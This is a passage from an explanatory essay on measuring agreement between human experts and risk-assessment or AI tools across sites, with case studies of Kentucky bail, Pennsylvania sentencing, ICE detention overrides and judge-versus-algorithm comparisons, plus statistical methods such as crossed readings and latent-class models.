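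That could still be slightly too high if some judges had not heard the risk levels before the law. The cut-off between low and moderate risk provides a check, because defendants on both sides got the same recommendation. The gap in lenient bail rates at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation alone added 4.6 to 6.2 points. Just above the cut-off at 14, 16% of defendants got lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by 30–40% for marginal cases.

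Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that state law had recommended release. If judges responded only to information about the defendant, the recommendation should have had no effect, since most already knew the risk level. The idea that judges respond only to information also fits poorly with the results for the most obviously low-risk defendants, who faced only misdemeanour charges and had zero points on the checklist. A "low risk" label gave judges almost no new information about them, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

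The blame explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because overriding it meant giving a reason, or because they thought it stated what the legislature wanted. Under any of these explanations, two courts with identical risk scores could have different agreement rates because only one turns the scores into recommendations.

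### Pennsylvania: agreement with a tool that judges ignored

In 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool that had almost no influence. It estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend. If the risk was low or high, the tool advised the judge to seek more information, usually a report on the defendant's background; otherwise, the form showed "NA".

For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges. Almost all ignored the tool. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. One judge, who didn't believe the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

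Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Many of the judges wanted more data, and some were enthusiastic about other risk tools. But the commission that developed this one had removed the risk scores from the form after public opposition, and the pandemic had disrupted its training plans. The judges also had settled habits, with some ordering a report for every trial case, some only for serious ones, and some almost never.

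Such habits can produce any agreement rate. Suppose the tool advises ordering a report in 40% of cases, and an evaluator reads "NA" as advice not to order one. A judge who always orders reports will agree with the tool 40% of the time, and a judge who never does will agree 60% of the time. If the two sit in different counties, the evaluator will find a 20-point gap between the counties, even though neither judge's decisions depend on the advice.

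Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so the tool may have had even less influence on other judges. Interviews alone would be weak evidence, because people don't always know what influences them. But the commission's data also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool arrived, so any agreement between the judges and the tool was probably coincidence.

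Kentucky's judges may well have had a lower agreement rate than some of Pennsylvania's, although the recommendation influenced them far more.

### Overrides in US immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013. It uses database records and an interview to rate each person's risk of fleeing and risk to public safety as low, medium or high. Originally, it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. An officer states whether they agree with the recommendation and gives reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

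Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million of these assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers overrode the tool much more often when it rated a person a low security risk than when it rated a person a high one. To find out why, Koulish and Calvo used the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which divides a gap into the part that recorded variables explain and the part they do not.

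| | Version 2.3 (around 2012–2013) | Version 6.3 (2015–2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, low security risk | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Override rate, high security risk | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Explained by the model | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Unexplained | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Koulish and Calvo call the unexplained part "punitive bias" and conclude that it was larger in the later version. That label is too strong, because the model includes the person's flight risk, the office, its caseload and the time left before the election, but not the person's criminal record or family ties. An officer who overrode a low rating because of something in the file would add to the unexplained part, even if the reason was good.

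The law could also produce part of the gap. ICE has to detain some people regardless of risk, such as those with certain convictions, and officers have no reason to override the tool when it recommends detaining them. This group made up about 35% of cases in New York (Koulish and Evans, 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*). If it was concentrated among people with high security ratings, even completely unbiased officers would rarely override those ratings.

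Some overrides of a low security rating may have been lenient. From February 2015, the tool recommended release only for people with low ratings on both scales. Someone with a low security risk but a high flight risk could get a detention recommendation, and an officer who overrode it might have wanted to release them. The model treats harsh and lenient overrides the same.

Officers may also have used a lower threshold for detention than the tool did. They would then have overridden many low ratings and few high ones, even if their ranking of who was riskier matched the tool's. Whether that threshold was justified depends on the law, and partly on what happened to the people they released.

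The explained part may not be justified either. Most of it, 7.3 of the 8.7 points, came from the number of low-security-risk cases the office was handling. That number may help predict an override, but it does not describe the person ICE might detain.

### Overrides before the 2016 election

Changes over time are stronger evidence that something other than the tool affected officers. As the 2016 presidential election approached, the overall override rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although ICE used the same version of the tool throughout. The increase was in cases with low security ratings.

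Keeping the version constant rules out a change in scoring, but the mix of cases can still change. Koulish and Calvo report that more people with a high flight risk and a low security risk entered the system as the election approached. Offices also became busier, and the correlation between the number of days left before the election and an office's caseload was −0.85. With the two so closely linked, a regression cannot reliably separate the effect of the election from the effect of workload.

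The ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on Monday, September 26, 2016. In the surrounding 44 days, officers overrode 26% of low-security-risk ratings on average, but they overrode 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday. The mix of cases is unlikely to change that much overnight, so this jump is better evidence of political influence than the slower rise. However, it covers only two days, with an average of roughly 115 low-risk cases a day. The paper's regression table for the same period puts the low-risk override rate at 7.4%, which is inconsistent with the 26%.

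### Changing the tool to reduce overrides

A falling override rate can mean that experts have started to follow the tool, or that someone has changed the tool to match the experts' decisions. The second happened at ICE, where a January 2014 memo from headquarters announced changes meant to bring recommendations closer to the decisions officers were already making, so that supervisors would have to override fewer of them. The new version gave more weight to criminal records, which reduced the number of people with low security ratings.

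Koulish and Evans report that ICE judged how well the tool worked by how often its staff overrode it. This gave the designers a reason to match officers' preferences even where they had little to do with risk. Some overrides may well have exposed real faults in the tool, but ICE would have had to compare them with a reference standard to learn which ones.

In February 2015, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond. In early 2017, the new administration widened arrests to include many more low-risk people, for whom the tool still recommended release. In New York, overrides for people with a low public-safety risk rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. In June, ICE removed the release recommendation as well, and the override rate quickly dropped. It dropped because the tool no longer recommended release, not because officers had become more willing to follow that advice.

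### New York's override rate of less than 1%

The Intercept reported that ICE's New York office had departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed the office's records for people with low ratings on both scales for a lawsuit against ICE. Those records suggest an explanation other than the extreme deference that the figure suggests on its own.

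| | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People rated low risk on both scales | 874 | 322 |
| Tool recommended release | 599 (69%) | 0 |
| Office released the person | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Office detained the person without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

In the earlier period, the tool recommended release 599 times, and the office overrode at least 251 of those recommendations, or 42%. This minimum assumes that the tool had recommended release for everyone the office released. In the later period, the tool made no release recommendations. It mostly did not recommend detention for these people either. In 2018 and the first nine months of 2019, it left 206 of 233 such cases to a supervisor. The office had no advice to follow or reject in these cases, but it still detained nearly everyone.

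ICE denied having a policy of refusing release and said that its cases explained the figures. According to the court's opinion in *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020), the agency pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. That could help explain a low release rate overall. It does much less to explain the fall from 40% to 3% among people whom ICE's own tool rated low risk on both scales, although the meaning of those ratings changed somewhat between versions of the tool.

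The parties settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to consider release case by case. Newsday reported that the office released people in only 0.8% of cases between then and February 2025, and that a judge found it had not complied.

### What removing the release recommendation did

The June 2017 change is also a natural experiment, but the result depends on the comparison period. Across all risk levels, New York released about 16% of people before the change and under 2% after it. Much of that fall had already happened by 2016, when the release rate was about 5.5%.

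*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) estimated the effect of removing the tool's release recommendation, using the suddenness of the change. The removal cut releases from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. Officers could still override the tool and order release, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The tool's influence therefore came partly through the supervisors, which a study of individual officers could easily miss.

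The result is similar to Kentucky's, but in the opposite direction. It is less clear-cut because, as Albright notes, ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so the halving combines the effects of the new predictions and the missing recommendation.

### Cases without any advice

An override rate covers only cases in which someone ran the tool. In June 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, reported that ICE had not assessed 79,977 of the 244,376 people it detained in the 2023 fiscal year, or 33%, down from 43% the year before. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* lists completion rates for required assessments of 100% in New York and Newark, 31.1% in Houston and 24.7% in Denver. Officers at offices with low completion rates, such as Houston, said that each office could "do things their way".

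Comparing agreement in Denver and New York would therefore set a quarter of Denver's cases against all of New York's. If Denver's officers ran the tool mainly when they expected to agree with it, their agreement rate would be high even if they ignored it in every difficult case. Each site should report how many cases required an assessment, how many got one, and how many of those assessments included a recommendation.

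ICE officers often gave inadequate reasons for overriding the tool, which limits how well those reasons can explain the overrides. Over two years, the agency released 11,754 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, about 3% of all its recommendations to detain. Inspectors examined a sample of 266 of these releases and found insufficient justification in 190.

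## Having experts from different sites judge the same cases

Each site's experts normally judge only their own site's cases, so a gap in agreement that remains after adjustment could still come from the AI, the experts or something unrecorded about the cases. A crossed reading, in which experts from every site judge the same cases, helps to separate these causes. The organisers mix random samples of cases from every site. The experts decide each case without seeing the AI's advice, the original decision or, ideally, where the case came from. The organisers run the AI on the same files and calculate how often it agrees with each site's experts on each site's cases. The same design works for judges reading bail files or annotators in different countries labelling the same posts.

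### Reading the results

Suppose routine records show 85% agreement at site A and 70% at site B. A crossed reading could produce any of these results:

| What differs | A's experts, A's cases | B's experts, A's cases | A's experts, B's cases | B's experts, B's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cases, or the AI's advice on them | 85% | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| The experts | 85% | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Only B's experts on B's cases | 85% | 85% | 85% | 70% |
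| Some of each | 85% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

Routine records supply only the first and last columns of figures, which are the same in every row.

In the top row, experts from both sites disagree with the AI more often on B's cases. The AI may be giving bad advice on them, it may be receiving bad data, or the cases may be harder. If the experts nearly always agree with one another about B's cases, the problem is probably the AI or its data. Re-entering some of the cases, as in the data entry check described earlier, can show which one it is. If the experts also disagree among themselves, B's cases are probably harder.

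In the second row, B's experts disagree with the AI more often on cases from every site, so B's patients don't explain the lower agreement at B. The experts may be following a local practice, using a different threshold or showing a bias.

The third row is harder to interpret. B's experts may know something about local patients that the files leave out, such as how far they live from a radiotherapy unit. The experts may also have recognised some patients and repeated their original decisions, so it is safer not to give them their own former cases.

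Real results will usually look more like the bottom row. The difference between the two sets of cases is nine points for A's experts and ten for B's, so the cases account for about 9.5 of the 15 points. The difference between the two groups of experts is five points on A's cases and six on B's, so the experts account for the other 5.5.

### Keeping the comparison fair

In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* (Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues, 2020), 11 Dutch tumour boards judged the same ten lung cancer patients, who came from five hospitals. The study did not involve AI. Every board received identical histories, test reports and scans. Lung specialists presented the patients at ordinary weekly meetings as second-opinion referrals, so that the boards would treat them like any others. This setting is more realistic than asking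 experts to work through test cases alone.

On average, two boards recommended the same broad treatment only 57.3% of the time. They disagreed partly because they read the scans differently, but boards that assigned a patient the same cancer stage still recommended different treatments. The researchers chose difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. Ten patients are too few to show whether hospitals judged their own patients differently from other hospitals' patients.

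Experts should also use the same equipment. In *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, Chen, Gale and colleagues (2011) gave 40 difficult mammograms to 16 American and 16 British radiologists, because American radiologists typically recall more women for further tests. But the two groups used displays of different resolution, so any difference in their readings could have come partly from the displays.

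The format of the files also affects how much readers agree. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered yes/no questions about what patients should do next. They agreed with one another most when they read the original human-written descriptions and least when they read AI-written summaries of conversations with patients. Experts in a crossed reading should therefore get the original file.

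Giving all the experts the same instruction about thresholds makes their readings more comparable, but it could also remove a real difference between sites. For example, in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, ten radiologists in India were all told to imagine a screening centre in a region where tuberculosis is common, and to avoid missing cases. One solution is to ask experts for both their usual decision and an estimate of the risk. If two groups estimate the same risks but make different decisions, they have different thresholds.

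### Separating the sources of variation

The multilevel model described earlier separates differences between sites from differences between experts at the same site. In a crossed reading, many experts judge each case, so the model can also estimate two more components of the variation in agreement with the AI:

- **Case:** some cases produce more disagreement with the AI, whoever reads them.
- **Expert by case:** an expert who is usually typical departs from colleagues on a particular case.

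The last component mixes settled personal views with plain inconsistency. To separate them, the organisers need some experts to read the same cases twice.

Experts can differ a lot on individual cases even if they are equally strict overall. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. Differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency.

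That figure is too high because their model has no case component, so it counts real differences between the answers as disagreement. For yes/no judgments, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two readers disagree. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a within-case variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or about 60%. This is still far more than the share due to leniency. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so retraining a few outliers would have achieved little.

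### How many cases and experts

The components determine how large a crossed reading has to be. Let V be the variance of each component. With two sites, m experts per site and n cases per site, the standard error of the gap between the two groups of experts is

√{2[V_expert/m + V_expert×case/(2mn)]}

and the standard error of the gap between the two sets of cases is

√{2[V_case/n + V_expert×case/(2mn)]}

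The first formula has no case variance term because both groups read the same cases, and the second has no expert variance term because the same experts read both sets of cases.

If average agreement is 80%, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose that 0.05 of this is variance between cases, 0.0064 is variance between experts (the square of the eight-point standard deviation used earlier), and the remaining 0.1036 is expert-by-case variance.

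| Experts per site | Cases per site | Total readings | Standard error, gap between experts | Standard error, gap between cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 800 | 6.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 500 | 8,000 | 5.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.2 points | 10.1 points |
| 13 | 85 | 4,420 | 3.3 points | 3.6 points |

An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap requires a standard error of about 3.6 points. Only the last design achieves this for both gaps. Adding more cases or more experts does not make up for having too few of the other.

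The medical students in the MedPerturb study took about five minutes per case. At that speed, the last design would take each expert 14 hours. But not every expert has to read every case. If each site had 16 experts, and each expert read 30 randomly chosen cases from each site, the study would be almost as precise and would take each expert five hours.

These formulas assume that experts from the same site do not share views about particular kinds of case. If they do, the model needs a site-by-case component and the study needs more cases.

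### Estimating error rates without a reference standard

Because several experts judge each case, some statistical models can estimate how often each expert is wrong even though nobody knows the right answers. These are called latent-class models. The best known, Dawid–Skene, works as follows for yes/no decisions:

1. Take the majority answer to each case as provisionally right.
2. Estimate every reader's sensitivity and specificity against those answers.
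3. Recalculate the probability that each case is a yes, giving more weight to readers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the third step, the odds that the correct answer for a case is yes start at p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated prevalence. Each reader's yes multiplies the odds by s/(1 − c), and each reader's no multiplies them by (1 − s)/c, where s and c are that reader's sensitivity and specificity.

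The model assumes that readers' errors are independent given the right answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that the model also has no measure of how difficult each case is. An alternative called GLAD does measure difficulty, but it assumes that each reader is as likely to raise a false alarm as to miss a true case, which fits poorly with experts who have different thresholds.

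Shared errors can make the model far too confident. Suppose that the correct answer is yes in half of all cases, and that six readers each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. Five of them, from site A, say yes to a case, and one from site B says no. If their errors are independent, the odds of a yes are 4⁵/4, or 256 to 1. But if A's experts trained together and always give the same answer, their five votes count as one, and the odds are even.

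Researchers who use panels of AI models as judges face the same problem, because the models often share training data. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three AI judges, two of them closely related. In this example, a method that assumes the judges are independent gives the wrong label even when it is given each judge's correct error rates.

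When experts from different sites judge the same cases, Dawid–Skene can favor the practice of the site with the most experts. If site A supplies nine experts and site B three, and the two sites follow different practices, the model will tend to treat A's practice as correct and B's experts as inaccurate. The high error rates it estimates for B's experts are therefore not evidence of bias at B.

The Hui–Walter model needs only two readers, such as the AI and one expert, but it also needs two populations. One population gives three independent numbers for five unknowns, as the first section explained. A second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its prevalence, which makes six numbers for six unknowns. According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the model assumes that prevalence differs between the populations, that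 errors are independent given the truth, and that each test is equally accurate in both populations.

The last assumption rules out the possibility that an AI performs worse at one site, so the model can't be used to test for it. An analyst can avoid this assumption by using three readers whose errors are independent. Three yes/no answers per case give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is enough to estimate the AI's accuracy separately on each site's cases. The most suitable readers would be the AI and two experts who trained in different places.

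Even then, the estimates can depend heavily on the independence assumption. *Estimating the Accuracy of Anal Cytology* applied a latent-class model to two smear tests and a biopsy in 261 patients. Dropping the assumption lowered the estimated sensitivity of one smear test from 0.74 to 0.47 and raised the estimated prevalence of disease from 32% to 50%. The two versions of the model classified only 47 patients differently.

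In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, latent-class models that wrongly assumed independent errors gave biased results, but the bias was much smaller than when an imperfect test was treated as the truth. An evaluator who would otherwise treat one site's experts as always right should therefore use a latent-class model and report how the results change under different assumptions about shared errors.

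### Two ceilings on agreement

An AI cannot match every expert when experts disagree, but it can agree with them more often than they agree with one another. If a share q of experts would say yes to a case, two experts chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The AI matches the most experts by giving the majority answer, which a share q or 1 − q of them would give, whichever is larger. If experts split 80–20 on every case, they agree with one another 68% of the time, and the best possible AI agrees with them 80% of the time.

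In the Dutch study, 10 of the 11 boards recommended surgery for one patient, while for another, six recommended treatment before surgery and five recommended surgery straight away. An AI that always chose each patient's most popular treatment would have matched 80 of the 110 recommendations, or 73%. No AI that gives one answer per patient could do better, so 70% agreement with these boards would be close to the maximum.

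This ceiling depends on the cases. A review, *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion*, describes a study in which seven European teams diagnosed the same 70 patients. The teams' agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for one common disease and 0.29 for another, so a hospital that saw more of the second disease would have a lower ceiling.

Better information can sometimes increase how much experts are able to agree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference.

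The AI's inconsistency sets the other ceiling on agreement. Asoglu and colleagues found ChatGPT-5 consistent across three runs in only 37.2% of gynaecological cancer cases. In each of the other cases, at most two of its three answers could match the tumour board's decision. Its average agreement therefore could not exceed 37.2% plus two-thirds of 62.8%, or 79%. ChatGPT-5 was less consistent on advanced cancers than on early ones, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 76% for advanced cancers and 81% for early ones.

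The study also reports low kappas, 0.26 and 0.33, between ChatGPT-5 and the board. Two oncologists scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 for appropriateness without knowing its source, and each kappa appears to compare one oncologist's scores for the board with the same oncologist's scores for ChatGPT-5. The kappas therefore do not seem to measure how often the treatments matched, since two different treatments could both score 5. On average, the board's recommendations got about 94% of the maximum score and ChatGPT-5's about 90%.

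Experts are inconsistent too, and an average can hide this. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* compared one AI's fixed decisions with those of five readers who marked cell nuclei on breast cancer slides. The readers worked first without software suggestions and later with suggestions from a different system. They agreed with the AI 54.7% of the time under both conditions. But in 19.6% of 5,188 paired readings, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. The 515 switches towards agreement and 503 away from it almost cancelled out.

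When the two readings in a pair differ, a fixed AI can match only one of them, so its average agreement across all the pairs could not exceed about 90%. The study cannot show how many of the changes were due to the AI's suggestions, because readers always worked without suggestions first and may have changed with experience. It also covers only five slides. Its estimates of the AI's agreement with a new reader working without suggestions ranged from 42% to 63%, depending on how strongly the AI's and the reader's decisions were assumed to be related.

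### Measuring decisions instead of style

Differences in how experts write can look like clinical disagreement. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used a language model to rewrite radiologists' chest X-ray reports in different styles. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. Jeong and colleagues then scored nine AI models by how closely the models' reports matched the originals and the rewritten versions.

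The change in style altered the rankings. On one dataset and one widely used score, condensing the normal findings moved the model Libra from first to second and another, CheXOne, from third to first. On a different score, one model's report fell from 0.83 to 0 because the rewritten reference summarised the normal findings instead of listing them. Two hospitals with equally good radiologists could therefore report different agreement with the same AI because one writes longer reports. Having experts choose findings and actions from a fixed list avoids most of this problem.

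Asking experts which of two AI answers they prefer is also a poor substitute for asking what they would do. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied clinicians' choices between pairs of AI answers. In 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, length, clarity and completeness accounted for slightly more of the explained variation in choices than accuracy and harmlessness did (51.6% against 48.3%). The preferred answer was no better on safety than the rejected one in 39–46% of comparisons, depending on the safety criterion.

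This does not mean the clinicians ignored safety. They chose an answer they had rated as worse on a given criterion only 2–4% of the time, and many of the other cases were ties in which both answers may have been safe. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety, since an answer that leaves out a warning can be dangerous. But if clinicians at one site like longer answers, researchers running a preference study could mistake this for a difference in medical judgment.

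### Shared errors and competing norms

If the AI and the experts at every site have learned the same mistake, having those experts judge the same cases will show high agreement everywhere. Adding more experts with the same training will not reveal the mistake.

Having experts from different sites judge the same cases also cannot show which site's standard is right. According to *The importance of the concept and histological criteria*, Western pathologists diagnose early cancers of the digestive tract mainly by whether abnormal cells have invaded the surrounding tissue. Japanese pathologists give more weight to how abnormal the cells and their arrangement look, and may diagnose cancer without any invasion. *Current Trends of Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Pathology Image Analysis* cites a comparison in which diagnoses under the two systems matched in only three of 20 cases.

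An AI trained on Japanese diagnoses would probably agree with pathologists more often in Tokyo than in Warsaw. A crossed reading would correctly show that the gap comes from the pathologists, since each group would apply its own criteria to everyone's slides. In 2000, an international panel proposed a shared five-category scale to reduce such differences. It can make diagnoses easier to compare, but whether a patient with one of these early growths should have surgery depends on how patients fare with and without surgery.

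## Using outcomes to learn who was right: bail and sentencing

In a bail case, the judge and the AI both predict something that can later be observed, such as whether the defendant comes back to court. Comparing their predictions with these outcomes could show whether a court with a low agreement rate is getting bad advice or overriding good advice.

Courts with the same law and the same tool can have very different agreement rates. New York City's release assessment scores how likely a person is to attend every court date. Before the first hearing, the judge and the lawyers on both sides receive one of three recommendations: release without bail or supervision, consider all options, or do not release without conditions. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021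 to 2023.

| Recommendation and charge | Agreement in the Bronx | Agreement in Brooklyn | Agreement in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, violent felony | 27% | 33% | 27–33% |
| Release, nonviolent felony | 72% | 58% | 39–43% |
| Do not release without conditions, nonviolent felony | 67% | 91–97% | 91–97% |

Differences in the cases do not seem to explain the whole gap. After adjustment for charges, criminal history, demographics and year, judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn were still 11 and 9 percentage points more likely than those in Staten Island to follow a recommendation to release.

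In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges agreed most often with advice to release and least often with advice against it. They released more people whatever the tool recommended, which suggests a more lenient threshold rather than more trust in the tool. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations, so the disagreements may not be overrides.

Virginia has a sentencing tool that identifies people convicted of nonviolent offences who could receive an alternative to jail or prison. Among those it rated low risk, the share who got an alternative ranged from 22% to 67% across the state's 31 judicial circuits, and from 7% to 85% across individual judges.

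Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found a similar spread in bail decisions in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study from the research organisation RAND. When the risk assessment tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

### Selective labels

We can check who was right by looking at what defendants did after the decision, but only for those who were released. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

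Suppose a judge and a tool would each release 70 of the same 100 defendants, but not the same 70. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 6 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 3 |
| Only the tool | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 20 | Unknown |

Nine of the judge's 70 releases ended in misconduct, or 12.9%. The judge detained all ten people whom only the tool would have released, so we don't know how many of them would have committed misconduct. The tool's rate could be anything from 8.6%, if none of them would have, to 22.9%, if all of them would have. It would be lower than the judge's if fewer than three would have.

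Detained defendants may be riskier than released defendants with the same risk score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If so, assuming that both groups would have behaved alike makes the tool look better than it is.

The New York report has a version of this problem. It notes that 90% of the people whom the tool recommended releasing, and whom courts released, attended every court date. This is good evidence about the people released, but weaker evidence that judges were wrong to refuse release to others with the same recommendation, because the judges may have picked out the people least likely to return.

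### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around the problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode the tool in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

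By these figures, about half of all overrides were harsh ones, in which the judge detained someone whom the tool would have released, so we can't observe whether that person would have committed misconduct if released. Outcomes are available for the lenient overrides. Defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it. But the tool had rated these people as riskier, and a judge could accept that rating and still think the risk low enough for release, so the difference doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes.

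Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate the judge's leniency from the judge's ability to predict misconduct. Suppose defendants fall into five equal groups, whose misconduct rates if released would be 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. A strict judge who releases the three safest groups has a misconduct rate of 10% among those released. A lenient judge who releases the four safest has a rate of 12.5%. The strict judge's rate is lower, even though both judges rank the defendants perfectly by risk.

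If the algorithm also ranks the groups correctly, its misconduct rate is 10% when it releases 60% of defendants and 12.5% when it releases 80%. Each judge therefore matches the algorithm at their own release rate. A third judge who releases 80% of defendants with a misconduct rate of 15% does 2.5 percentage points worse than the algorithm, and leniency cannot explain the difference because both release the same share.

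The algorithm's rate is easy to calculate here because the example gives everyone's risk. In real data, the researchers had to estimate it, which they did in three steps:

1. Take all the defendants with risk scores at or below some cutoff. For each judge, calculate the share of these people whom the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff went free.
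2. Repeat this for a range of cutoffs and join the results. This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges used.
3. Subtract the algorithm's rate from each judge's rate at the same release rate. Then estimate the share of judges who did better or worse, allowing for the chance error in each judge's figures.

For example, suppose a cutoff covers the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Suppose also that judges who release 85% of this group see a misconduct rate of 11.5%, and judges who release 95% see a rate of 12.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 13% at full release, which is the estimated misconduct rate for an algorithm that released everyone in the group.

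This works only if chance largely decides which judge gets which case. In this city, judges covered rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time and place could come before different judges for reasons unrelated to their risk. Every judge's defendants then have the same average risk, and if one judge released all of theirs, the outcomes would show that average.

### What the comparison found

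On average, the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

That last figure is much less certain than the others. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 41% to 97%. The standard error for the 90% is 6 points, and even allowing for that error, a large majority of judges do worse than the algorithm.

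Judges who overrode the tool more often were not significantly better or worse at predicting misconduct. The better and worse judges also overrode it for similar kinds of defendants, as far as the recorded information shows. Two courts could therefore have the same agreement rate even if overrides improved decisions in one and worsened them in the other.

The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance use and finances, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This did not detectably change their defendants' misconduct rates.

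A judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict the same judge's results in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who was good. A court could use this method to evaluate its override policy, but it would be risky to use it to discipline a particular judge.

### How much depends on the extrapolation

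The method's weakest point is that it extends a line to a release rate that few judges may reach. In the invented example, the line implies that 22.5% of the last 5% of the group would commit misconduct. If even lenient judges detain these people because they are exceptionally dangerous, the true figure might be 60%. The misconduct rate for the whole group would then be about 14.9% instead of 13%, and a judge with a rate of 15% would be about as good as the algorithm.

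Angelova and colleagues tested this assumption by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and calculating best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The assumption matters less here than it might elsewhere, because at low risk scores there was usually at least one judge who released everybody.

Without random assignment, the same data would have shown almost nothing about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. If the researchers had assumed only that either none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

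Comparing courts takes more care than comparing judges at one court, because defendants are not randomly assigned to the Bronx or Staten Island. An analyst would have to run the extrapolation separately within each borough, using judges who draw from the same pool of cases. The results would show how much worse or better each borough's judges do than the tool, and whether they differ mainly in threshold.

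### Skill and threshold in medicine

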